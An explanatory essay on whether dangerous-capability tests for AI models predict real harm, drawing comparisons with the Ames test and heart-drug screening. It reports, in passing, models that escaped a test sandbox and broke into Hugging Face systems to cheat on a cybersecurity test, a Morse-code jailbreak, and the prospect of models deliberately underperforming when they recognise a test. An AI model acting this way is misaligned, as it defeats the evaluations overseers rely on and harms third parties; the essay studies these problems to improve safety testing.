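# How well tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems predict real-world harm

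## What the tests are and what they are supposed to predict

A capability test measures what an AI model can do in a field where the ability could cause serious harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. Testers usually run a *battery*, a set of tests whose results they read together to reach one judgment. That judgment influences whether the company releases the model to the public and with what safeguards.

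All this assumes that a test result is evidence about real-world harm. It may be, but several steps lie between a score on a set of questions and, say, an outbreak of disease, and most tests cover only the early steps. How much we can conclude about harm from a result depends on how well researchers have checked the later ones.

### What a battery contains

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers methods ranging from cheap automated tests to trials with human volunteers. Question sets are among the cheaper methods. For instance, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (a benchmark is a standardised test for comparing models) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge close to what an attacker might want. A model's score is the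 share of questions it answers correctly.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and must complete a job with several steps on its own. In SWE-bench, it must repair software using a real bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In computer-security versions, it must find a flaw in a program and exploit it. A model with all the relevant information can still fail because it loses track of the task partway through or cannot recover from a mistake.

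In an expert red-team exercise, specialists ask the model whatever they like. A virologist might spend a few days playing an amateur with bad intentions, pressing the model wherever its answers are vague or wrong, and then judge whether its help would have got a real amateur past the hard parts. The result is more a judgment than a number, and it depends on the tester. Testers also miss things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

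*Uplift* is how much more people achieve with an AI model than with other resources, and an uplift trial measures it directly. Some volunteers attempt a task with the model, others with the internet alone, and the organisers compare how many succeed. One laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

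These methods differ so much in cost that developers tend to use them in order. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often start by comparing a new model with an older one that they judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, they can stop there, though the conclusion is then only as good as the earlier judgment. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for a bottleneck, a skill such as practical laboratory work that experts think stands between an attacker and severe harm. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they simulate a long stretch of an attack with volunteers, only some of whom have the model. Real assessments are less orderly, and the parts often run at the same time.

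### From a result to a release decision

Developers set out in advance what they will do with the results, in documents they call safety frameworks. A framework starts from a *threat model*, an account of who would cause which harm, and by which steps. The developer uses the threat model to set a *threshold*, the test result at which it must act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits not to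 release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halt development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded in August that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, though it did not announce that Astra had reached the threshold. Later that month, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. By November, according to OpenAI's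 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release to outside users. Reviewers also consider safeguards and signs that the model behaves as intended, so capability tests are now one input among several.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties decisions to "Critical Capability Levels". Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to bring about a particular severe harm. If the assessment puts a model below every level, Google deems the risk acceptable. It adds that such assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

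Anthropic has moved further away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, defined capability levels with required protections for each, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps a table of thresholds. But Anthropic says there that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. A test result is now evidence in that argument and no longer settles the matter by itself. The quality of this evidence also matters outside the companies because legislators have built on these frameworks. GovAI cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

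### Hazard, risk and the errors a test can make

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk. A *hazard* is the potential to cause harm under some conditions, while *risk* combines the likelihood and severity of harm under actual conditions. A tank of chlorine poses the same hazard in a guarded plant as in an open field, but a different risk. Capability thresholds mostly concern hazard. Google, for example, defines its levels by the harm a model could contribute to without any protective measures. The risk of a release also depends on who gets access, which requests the model refuses, and what defenders do.

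Judging a test requires comparing its results with a *reference outcome*, the outcome that the test is supposed to stand in for. Toxicologists did this for the Ames test, a quick screen that uses bacteria, by checking its results against whether the same chemicals caused cancer in rodents. As an invented example, suppose that 100 items go through a test and it later becomes clear which of them were hazardous.

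| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 8 | 18 |
| Test clears it | 2 | 72 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of hazardous items that the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of harmless items that it clears, here 72 of 90, also 80 per cent. The *base rate* is the share of all tested items that are hazardous, here 10 of 100, or 10 per cent. These three figures determine the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here 8 of 26, or about 31 per cent.

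Overall accuracy does not show most of this. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a program that detects a rare disease, where it is obvious what a good test has to do and accuracy is misleading because so few people are ill. A "test" that automatically cleared all 100 items in the table above would find nothing, yet it would be right 90 times, more often than the real test.

Nobody can yet measure how accurately dangerous-capability tests classify AI models, because there are few advanced models, they change every few months, and there is no agreed list of which past models were truly hazardous and which were truly harmless. So when a developer reports that a model passed its tests, readers don't know how often models that pass turn out to be dangerous.

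*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. *Predictive validity* is how well its results predict a later outcome outside the test. A test can have high construct validity but low predictive validity. For example, a written driving exam may measure knowledge of the rules well but predict little about who will crash.

### The chain from score to harm

The inference from a test to harm runs through five stages:

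score → underlying capability → what a person or agent achieves with it → an attempt → harm

Each arrow is a separate claim, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Even the step from score to capability is less direct than it looks. Jo and Wilson point out that most AI testers rely, usually without stating it, on a simple theory from the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

The observed score φ equals the true ability θ plus an error ε. The error is random, has nothing to do with ability, and averages zero, so a long enough test should come close to θ. People taking exams fit this tolerably well. AI models do not, because small changes in the wording or the set-up push their performance in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson therefore propose a longer sum:

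φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here s(x) is the shift that comes from the phrasing x of a question, r(h) the shift from technical settings h, such as how much randomness goes into the answers, and g(c) the shift from the context c, such as the instructions that come before the question. The dots stand for any other shifts. If a test uses the same settings and context throughout, adding more questions does not average out their effect. To check this link, testers have to vary the phrasing, settings and tools to see whether the score changes, and compare the score with other tests of the same ability. Few seem to do even part of this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

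The next step is from what a model can do to what somebody achieves with it. The same model can help one user a great deal and another hardly at all. CSIS describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the rungs are money, skill, materials, staff and access. A state programme starts with most rungs in place, while a novice has few. AI can add some rungs but not others. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge. An uplift trial tests this step for people. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a complete task in a realistic setting, without human help.

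Uplift trials take months, and by the time they finish, newer models are out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. Building the statistical model would also show how well benchmarks predict uplift. But it would first require trials on a fair number of different AI models, separately in each field, because the scores that predict danger in biology may not predict it in cybersecurity.

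A person who could do harm must also attempt it, which depends on their motives, their fear of getting caught, and whether the model provides help. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separates a model's hazardous knowledge, its readiness to refuse, and the harmfulness of its answers, because none of these determines the others. A model that has extensive hazardous knowledge may refuse to share it, while one that refuses nearly every request may give usable help on the few it answers. To check whether ability leads to attempts, investigators need records of misuse from developers' monitoring and from the police, along with some estimate of the misuse that both miss.

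Autonomous agents may cause harm without a human attacker, so the question becomes what the model tends to do with its abilities, which is called its *propensity*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of measuring both propensity and capability as nascent. In a real case from July 2026, recounted by CSIS, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

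Finally, an attempt can fail because materials do not arrive, a defender fixes the vulnerability, or a laboratory culture dies. To measure this final link, researchers would need to count attacks and the damage they did, then compare those figures with what the same attackers would have managed without AI. That comparison is hard to make even for ordinary crime.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

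A developer who uses a test to argue that a model is safe needs a trustworthy negative result, so the test must have high sensitivity, meaning that it misses very few hazardous models. Specificity matters more when the developer is arguing that a model is dangerous, because then the positive result has to be trustworthy.

Testers cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use a stand-in, or proxy task. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley observe that failure at the proxy shows safety only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, the failure proves little. Success at the proxy shows danger only if it is *sufficient* for the dangerous task when combined with what the attacker already has. A virology exam might come close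 to meeting the first condition, but it plainly does not meet the second, because making a virus takes more than answering questions.

This is why question sets were convenient while models did badly on them. If a model knew less than the experts, and the experts' knowledge was only part of what an attack takes, a developer could conclude that the model was not much help, without working out how scores relate to work in a laboratory. The argument was not conclusive, because someone far below expert level can still learn from a tutor who is also below it. But it took little effort to make, and developers relied on it. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release.

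CSIS notes that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found frontier models ahead of expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Beating experts on these tests does not show that a model can get a novice through an experiment, so a high score leaves the danger uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. OpenAI likewise said of Astra that it could not rule out danger. A developer can reach that conclusion about a harmless model or a dangerous one, because it reflects the limits of the evidence as much as the model itself.

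Harder tests could in principle restore the old argument, but only for a while, because benchmarks become saturated. Ulurmak and Kurban summarise an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks, in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the test barely distinguished between them.

### Two premises behind the safety argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify two assumptions that developers make when they use test results to argue that a model is safe. The first is that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot use that capability to cause harm. The second is that before a dangerous capability arrives, testers will see a *precursor*, an easier ability that gives warning.

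Under its framework, Google accepts a model that falls below its thresholds because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and it calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer.

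Barnett and Thiergart doubt the first premise because a failed task is harder to interpret than a completed one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether it lacked the ability or they did a poor job of *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that bring out a model's full ability. The premise can still hold for misuse by people, because testers only have to find everything an attacker could get out of the model, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. That advantage shrinks if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, leak or become public. The standard is much higher for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester drew out, or underperform in tests on purpose.

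The second premise can fail in two ways. The precursor ability and the dangerous one may emerge so close together that a model gains both between one round of tests and the next. Or they may arrive at the same time, for instance because a single improvement in training produces both, so that the precursor gives no warning. Google's answer is to test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress speeds up, which addresses the first problem but not the second. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some orderings look safe. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they deny that anyone can rigorously establish such an order for every dangerous ability.

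They argue mainly from what tests can show in principle and do not count how often either premise has failed in practice. A premise that nobody can guarantee may still hold most of the time. A model that passed its tests but later proved to have had the dangerous ability all along would be evidence against the first premise, and a dangerous ability that appeared with no precursor in any earlier test would be evidence against the second.

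## How chemical and drug screens fared against real outcomes

Toxicologists have a long record of how often their tests turn out right, while AI developers have little. Since the 1970s, toxicologists have used quick laboratory tests to predict which chemicals cause cancer and have compared the predictions with animal studies. The best-known test detected nine in ten carcinogens when its developers first checked it, but about half in a larger collection of chemicals decades later.

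Toxicologists wanted a quick test for carcinogens because the direct test, a rodent study, is slow and expensive. Researchers typically give a chemical to groups of 50 to 100 animals at the highest dose the animals can tolerate (Goodman and Wilson, 1991, *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data*). The standard study runs for two years, most of a rodent's life, before pathologists count the tumours. *Genomic Models of Short-Term Exposure Accurately Predict Long-Term Chemical Carcinogenicity* (Gusenleitner, Auerbach and colleagues, 2014) estimates that fewer than 2 per cent of the chemicals on the market have been tested this way.

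### How the Ames test works

Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed his test in the early 1970s. It uses strains of *Salmonella* bacteria with a defect in one of the genes for making histidine, an amino acid they need to grow. Unlike ordinary *Salmonella*, these strains must get histidine from their surroundings unless a new mutation reverses the defect.

A technician mixes millions of these bacteria with the chemical and an extract of rodent liver, then pours the mixture onto a plate that has too little histidine for colonies to form. After three days in an incubator, each bacterium that has regained the ability to make histidine has grown into a visible colony, and the technician counts the colonies. A few bacteria mutate back even without the chemical, so the technician compares the count with plates that received none. *Ames test study designs for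 nitrosamine mutagenicity testing* (Thomas, Wills and colleagues, 2023) counted a result as positive if there were at least twice as many colonies as on the untreated plates, or three times as many for some strains. Laboratories also repeat the experiment at several doses, because a real effect should grow with the dose.

The liver extract matters because many chemicals become dangerous only after the body has processed them. According to *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay* (Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini, 2010), early mutation tests missed most known carcinogens. Then a researcher added mouse liver extract, and dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen that had looked harmless in such tests, caused mutations. Ames's group got the same result for various other carcinogens with rat liver.

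Researchers also made the bacteria easier to damage by giving them a faulty outer wall that lets large molecules in and removing one of their DNA repair systems. The liver extract is better at activating chemicals than at making them harmless. These features make the test more sensitive, at some risk of false alarms.

The link to cancer comes from what Anderson and Styles (1978), in *The bacterial mutation test*, call the somatic-mutation theory. On this theory, a cancer starts with a mutation in a cell of the body, so a chemical that causes cancer should also cause mutations. Bacteria and people both store their genes in DNA, so a chemical that damages DNA in one may well damage it in the other. According to Claxton and colleagues, there was almost no evidence in the mid-twentieth century that mutation played a role in cancer, and the Ames test did much to change that. Studies of tumour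 DNA have since confirmed the role of mutation. But the theory may not explain every cancer, and bacteria have no organs, hormones or immune system, so researchers had to find out by experiment how well the test predicts cancer.

### The first checks against animal studies

McCann, Choi and colleagues, including Ames, ran about 300 chemicals through the test. *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test* (1975) reported that 156 of 174 carcinogens caused mutations, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. Few of the "non-carcinogens" did. The researchers put the word in quotation marks because it is very hard to establish that a chemical does not cause cancer.

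Researchers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries then compared the Ames test with five other tests in *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* (Purchase, Longstaff and colleagues, 1978). They used published animal studies to choose 58 carcinogens and 62 non-carcinogens. They gave the chemicals code numbers, so that the people running the tests did not know which were carcinogens, and ran each test once.

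| Test | What it looks for | Carcinogens flagged | Non-carcinogens cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames test | Mutations in bacteria | 53 of 58 | 58 of 62 |
| Cell transformation | Abnormal growth of mammalian cells | 53 of 58 | 60 of 62 |
| Degranulation | Changes to membranes from rat liver | 41 of 58 | 44 of 62 |
| Sebaceous gland | Loss of oil glands in mouse skin | 39 of 58 | 39 of 61 |
| Tetrazolium reduction | A colour change in mouse skin | 23 of 58 | 44 of 60 |
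| Implant | Tissue reaction around an implant in mice | 19 of 51 | 56 of 59 |

The four weaker tests also had a rationale, as such tests were often based on an observed effect of carcinogens on living tissue. Yet the tetrazolium test flagged 40 per cent of the carcinogens and 27 per cent of the harmless chemicals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the weaker tests to the two good ones would mostly have added false alarms. Purchase and colleagues advised readers to treat every such test result as "an arbitrary response", however well it fits a theory of cancer, and to trust a test only as far as its results have matched those from animals.

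The Ames test did well even on some hard cases. Eight carcinogens in the set had a harmless close relative, and the test got all eight pairs right. One pair was 2-naphthylamine, which causes cancer, and 1-naphthylamine, which the researchers classed as harmless.

The Ames test also found carcinogens that nobody had suspected. In *Mutagenicity of carcinogenic heterocyclic amines in Salmonella typhimurium YG strains*, Nohmi and Watanabe (2021) describe how Takashi Sugimura of Japan's National Cancer Center wondered whether smoke from broiled fish might cause mutations. His group used the test to isolate a family of chemicals, the heterocyclic amines, from cooked food, and later studies showed that they cause cancer in rodents. Because the test results came before the animal results, these chemicals are better evidence that the test can predict cancer than chemicals whose effects were already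 published.

### Why later figures were lower

*Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (Raymond Tennant and colleagues, 1987) compared the results of the Ames test and three tests on mammalian cells with those of recent two-year rodent studies of 73 chemicals by the US National Cancer Institute and National Toxicology Program. Each test agreed with the rodent results for only about 60 per cent of the chemicals. A companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens* (Tennant, Spalding and colleagues, 1987), reported that the Ames test detected only about half of the carcinogens.

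A larger count by researchers at two US regulators, cited in *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data* (McCarren, Springer and Whitehead, 2011), gave similar results. The Ames test was positive for 275 of 557 rodent carcinogens and 85 of 431 non-carcinogens, a sensitivity of 49 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Of the 360 chemicals that tested positive, 76 per cent were carcinogens. Of the 628 that tested negative, 45 per cent were carcinogens, not much less than the 56 per cent in the whole collection. A positive result was useful evidence of danger, but a negative one did little to show that a chemical was safe.

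The bacterial test's accuracy fell because the choice of chemicals had changed. In the ICI study, 49 of the 58 carcinogens came from three chemical families (polycyclic hydrocarbons, aromatic amines and alkylating agents) that researchers already associated with DNA damage. Many of the harmless chemicals, including caffeine, cholesterol and vitamin B12, were also easy to classify correctly. The researchers classed some natural products of the body as harmless without any animal study, because there was no reason to suspect them. Purchase and colleagues warned against applying their figures to new types of chemical.

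Many carcinogens do not act by causing mutations. Diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic hormone, causes tumours by disrupting the body's hormones. Asbestos acts through its physical form, and some liver poisons cause cancer by repeatedly damaging tissue, so that cells keep multiplying to repair it. A test for mutations will usually miss such substances, however carefully a laboratory runs it.

With invented numbers, it is easy to see how much this matters. Suppose that the test flags 95 per cent of the carcinogens that damage DNA and 5 per cent of the others. If *m* is the share of carcinogens in the collection that damage DNA, then

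sensitivity = 0.95*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*)

Sensitivity is about 90 per cent when *m* is 95 per cent, and 50 per cent when *m* is 50 per cent. The test's detection rate for each kind of carcinogen is the same in both cases, yet the figures are as far apart as those of 1975 and 1987. A sensitivity figure therefore depends on the items tested as well as on the test, and it applies only to items of a similar kind. Toxicologists use the term *applicability domain* for the kinds of items on which they have shown that a test works.

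It can be hard to tell from outside whether a new item is within the domain. McCarren and colleagues at the drug company Novartis ran into this problem when they tried to predict Ames results by computer from a chemical's structure. Models of this type reached 73 to 85 per cent accuracy on published collections, but the same methods did markedly worse on Novartis's own chemicals. The published collections contained few chemicals like the ones the company needed to judge. Most of the published chemicals were small, with a median molecular weight of 229, against 415 at Novartis, and 54 per cent were positive in the Ames test, against 13 per cent of the company's.

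Using a test to make decisions also changes which cases it is later applied to. Claxton and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 of 525 marketed drugs, about 7 per cent, caused mutations in bacteria, and they attribute the low figure to early screening by drug companies. Any carcinogens left after such screening will mostly be ones that the test cannot detect, so a low rate of positives among the remaining drugs is poor evidence that they are safe.

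### Nitrosamines: failure inside a class

Nitrosamines are a class of chemicals that includes some very potent carcinogens. Manufacturers have had to withdraw medicines that contained them as impurities. In early work that Thomas and colleagues describe, the Ames test missed 9 of 18 nitrosamines that cause cancer in rodents, even though nitrosamines damage DNA and so should suit the test.

Many of these misses seem to have come from how laboratories ran the test. In a later analysis of only those studies that met modern guidelines, the Ames test gave a positive result for 93 to 97 per cent of the nitrosamines that caused cancer in rodents. It gave a negative result for 55 to 86 per cent of the harmless ones, depending on the database. Thomas and colleagues at the drug company GSK then varied the test conditions one by one. For the two nitrosamines they studied, the test was most sensitive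 when they used hamster liver extract, dissolved the chemical in water or methanol, and left it with the bacteria and extract for thirty minutes before plating. Under these conditions, they got a positive result for N-nitrosomethylethylamine, a carcinogen that had tested negative in the early work.

The researchers already knew that this chemical caused cancer when they looked for test conditions that would detect it. Their result shows that the old negative was a failure of procedure, but not how many harmless nitrosamines would test positive under the same conditions, and they worked with only three chemicals. Similarly, vinyl chloride, an industrial gas that causes liver cancer in workers, tested negative in the ICI study, although the same laboratory reliably got a positive result when it tested the chemical as a gas.

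Purchase and colleagues proposed that before testing a new chemical, a laboratory should run a known carcinogen and a harmless relative from the same chemical class, and continue only if the test tells them apart. In their own data, the weaker tests failed this check on a pair of nitrosamines. The implant test cleared both chemicals, while the sebaceous-gland and tetrazolium tests flagged the harmless one and cleared the carcinogen. Averages over all 120 chemicals would have hidden these failures. The check was not always possible, because some carcinogens, including diethylstilboestrol, had no harmless relative available.

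### Strength in the test and strength in the animal

The Ames test measures how strongly a chemical causes mutations, as well as whether it causes them at all. Chemicals that produce more colonies at a given dose are stronger mutagens, and McCann and colleagues found that strength varied about a million-fold. However, the strongest mutagens are not necessarily the most dangerous carcinogens.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* concluded that the Ames test predicts very well whether a nitrosamine causes cancer in rodents, but that the strength of a nitrosamine's effect in the test has at best a weak relation to its strength in the animal. The test result and the cancer both begin with a chemical change to DNA. In an animal, though, the result also depends on how much of the chemical reaches each organ, how fast the body breaks it down, and what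 happens as a damaged cell grows into a tumour, none of which occurs in bacteria on a plate. According to McCarren and colleagues, measuring strength in the Ames test also doesn't improve the yes-or-no prediction of cancer.

This is unfortunate, because regulators often need to know a carcinogen's potency most of all. Goodman and Wilson argue that knowing how potent a carcinogen is is always more useful than knowing only that it causes cancer. Ames, Magaw and Gold (1987) took a similar approach to setting priorities in *Ranking possible carcinogenic hazards*, comparing each carcinogen's potency in rodents with the amount that people take in. They presented the results as a ranking of concerns because they believed animal tests cannot predict the absolute risk to people.

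### The animal studies were imperfect too

Rodent studies of the same chemical often give different results, although this section has so far treated them as the right answer. Gottmann, Kramer and colleagues (2001), in *Data quality in predictive toxicology*, found 121 cases in which a chemical had rodent results from both the US government's programme and the scientific literature. The two sources agreed on whether the chemical was a carcinogen in only 57 per cent of cases. Taking account of species, sex and strain did not improve the figure much.

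A rough calculation shows what this could do to the apparent accuracy of a quick test. Suppose that every rodent study gives the right answer with probability *r*, and that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Two studies agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If repeated rodent studies agree 57 per cent of the time, *r*, the chance that a single study is right, must be about 69 per cent. Even a quick test that never made a mistake would then match a single rodent study only about 69 per cent of the time, so an agreement of 60 per cent looks much less bad.

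The real ceiling was probably higher for Tennant's group because they used standardised government studies, whereas studies in the literature vary widely in design. The chemicals that researchers choose to retest may also be unusually doubtful cases. The first checks of the Ames test found more than 90 per cent agreement, which would be nearly impossible if the animal results were this unreliable. Those checks presumably used strong carcinogens on which most animal studies agreed.

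Lin, Gold and Freedman (1995) note in *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance* that there is too little human data to verify most predictions from rodent cancer tests, so they examined how well results in mice predict results in rats. The two species agree on about 75 per cent of chemicals in the government studies, though measurement error could make that figure too high or too low. *Animal to human translation*, a review of studies comparing animal and human results, includes one of 287 registered drugs, in which rodent and human results agreed for 146, or 51 per cent. Regulators are unlikely to approve a drug that strongly causes cancer in people, so many of the disagreements probably involve drugs that cause tumours only in rodents.

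Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, became the best-known example. In the 1970s, researchers found bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was about 5 per cent saccharin. Canada banned it as a food additive, and the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to do the same, but Congress stopped the ban and required a warning label instead. Later experiments traced the tumours to the chemistry of rat urine. At very high doses of sodium saccharin, small crystals form in the urine and damage the bladder lining. Cells in the lining multiply to repair the damage, and some turn cancerous over the rat's lifetime.

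Toxicologists do not expect saccharin to cause bladder cancer in people as it does in rats, because human urine is too different. Studies of people who used saccharin found no consistent rise in bladder cancer, and the United States removed it from its official list of carcinogens in 2000. Saccharin is generally negative in the Ames test. That result is a miss if the test is judged against outcomes in rats, but it now looks correct for people.

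### A false alarm in heart-drug screening

Drug companies faced a related problem with drugs that block hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells and helps them reset after each beat. Blocking it can delay the reset and set off *torsades de pointes*, a rapid irregular rhythm that can kill. Several drugs did this to patients, including the antihistamine terfenadine and the stomach drug cisapride, and regulators or manufacturers took them off the market. In 2005, international guidelines made a laboratory test for hERG blocking a routine part of drug development. The test is cheap enough to run early, and companies often dropped drugs that did badly on it.

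Verapamil, a long-established drug for high blood pressure and some heart conditions, is an example of the kind of useful drug that developers may have been discarding because of the hERG test. It blocks the hERG channel at concentrations close to those in patients' blood, yet it very rarely causes the dangerous heart rhythm that the test is meant to predict. It also blocks a calcium channel, which reduces the current flowing into heart cells and largely offsets the delay in electrical recovery caused by blocking hERG. The test correctly measures a drug's effect on the hERG channel, but that effect alone isn't enough to predict how the whole heart will respond.

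The US Food and Drug Administration and other organisations responded in 2013 with the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). Laboratories measure a drug's effect on several channels and enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, which calculates how the effects combine. They then look for anything the model missed, first in heart cells grown from human stem cells and later in heart recordings from early trials in people. The programme used 28 drugs that specialists had already sorted into high, intermediate and low risk, calibrating the model on 12 and holding back the other 16 to test it.

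Verapamil was among the 12, so the model's success with it is not independent evidence. The check is small, and it compares the model's results with expert judgment about rare events in patients. Still, CiPA set out to test the step at which the old screen went wrong. Changing the limit on hERG blocking would not have done that, because no single limit can distinguish two drugs that block the channel equally but differ in their other effects.

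### Why IARC classifies hazard

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. *Ames Assay Transferred from the Microtiter Plate to the Planar Assay Format* counts 128 agents that IARC lists as carcinogenic to humans, 95 as probably carcinogenic, 323 as possibly carcinogenic, and 500 as not classifiable. The categories do not rank substances by danger. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both listed as carcinogenic to humans because the evidence for each is strong, but smoking causes far more deaths.

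IARC classifies hazards rather than risks because risk depends on exposure, which differs between factory workers and shoppers and between countries, and can change after the classification. It identifies hazards even where the present risk is very low, since a new use could expose many more people. It leaves national regulators to decide how much exposure is acceptable in their own circumstances.

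This division of labour works as long as readers keep the two questions separate. For example, IARC lists one of the heterocyclic amines in cooked meat and fish as probably carcinogenic and others as possibly carcinogenic. Nohmi and Watanabe describe the link between eating these amines and human cancer as still debatable, and both statements can be true. IARC also revises a classification when it learns that a mechanism does not apply to people, as it did in the late 1990s when it moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable".

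### What carries over to AI tests

In AI testing, question sets and short agent tasks are the equivalent of the Ames test, and uplift trials or full exercises in realistic settings are the closest equivalent of rodent studies. A developer who claims that a cheap test predicts the results of such trials needs to state the claim's applicability domain, meaning the models, field, tools and kind of user it covers. A biology question set that predicted how much a chatbot helped novices in 2025 would still need to be checked on an agent that orders materials and operates laboratory equipment.

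Developers could also copy the control pairs that Purchase and colleagues proposed. They would run a new test on two similar models, one that can do the dangerous task, according to independent evidence, and one that cannot. If the test fails to distinguish them, its result for a third model means very little. Suitable pairs would be hard to find without an agreed list of dangerous past models, which is a reason to preserve old models and run at least some expensive trials on them.

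A threshold on a benchmark score needs similar care, because it only makes sense if a higher score means more danger. The nitrosamines suggest that developers have to show this link separately, even for a test that is good at distinguishing dangerous items from harmless ones. A developer who checks cheap tests against a single uplift trial may misjudge them, because the trial's result could be wrong. Researchers would need to repeat the 153-participant trial that CSIS reports, with other tasks and volunteers, before treating its result as settled.

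Toxicologists have an easier job than AI testers because the chemicals they test do not change. N-nitrosomethylethylamine is the same molecule today as when early researchers cleared it, so Thomas and colleagues could correct the old result, and every later laboratory can use the correction. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and even the same model can do more with better elicitation, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

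AI models also differ from chemicals in that they may recognise a test, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Toxicologists who discover that the Ames test misses hormones can use another test, and the hormones will not adapt to it. But if a model deliberately does badly whenever it recognises a test, a second test may fail in the same way. More capable models are likely to be better at this, so false negatives could be concentrated among the models where they would matter most.

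## The arithmetic of screening with several tests

When a single test flags a model, the probability that the model is hazardous depends heavily on the base rate of hazardous models. With several tests, it also depends on the rule for combining the results and on how often the tests are wrong about the same model.

### What a flag is worth

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Of all the models tested, a share *bs* are hazardous and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) are harmless but flagged anyway. The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

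positive predictive value = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

The *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared models that are harmless, follows in the same way:

negative predictive value = (1 − *b*)*c* / [(1 − *b*)*c* + *b*(1 − *s*)]

For a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, the formulas give these results:

| Base rate | Flagged models that are hazardous | Cleared models that are harmless |
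|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |

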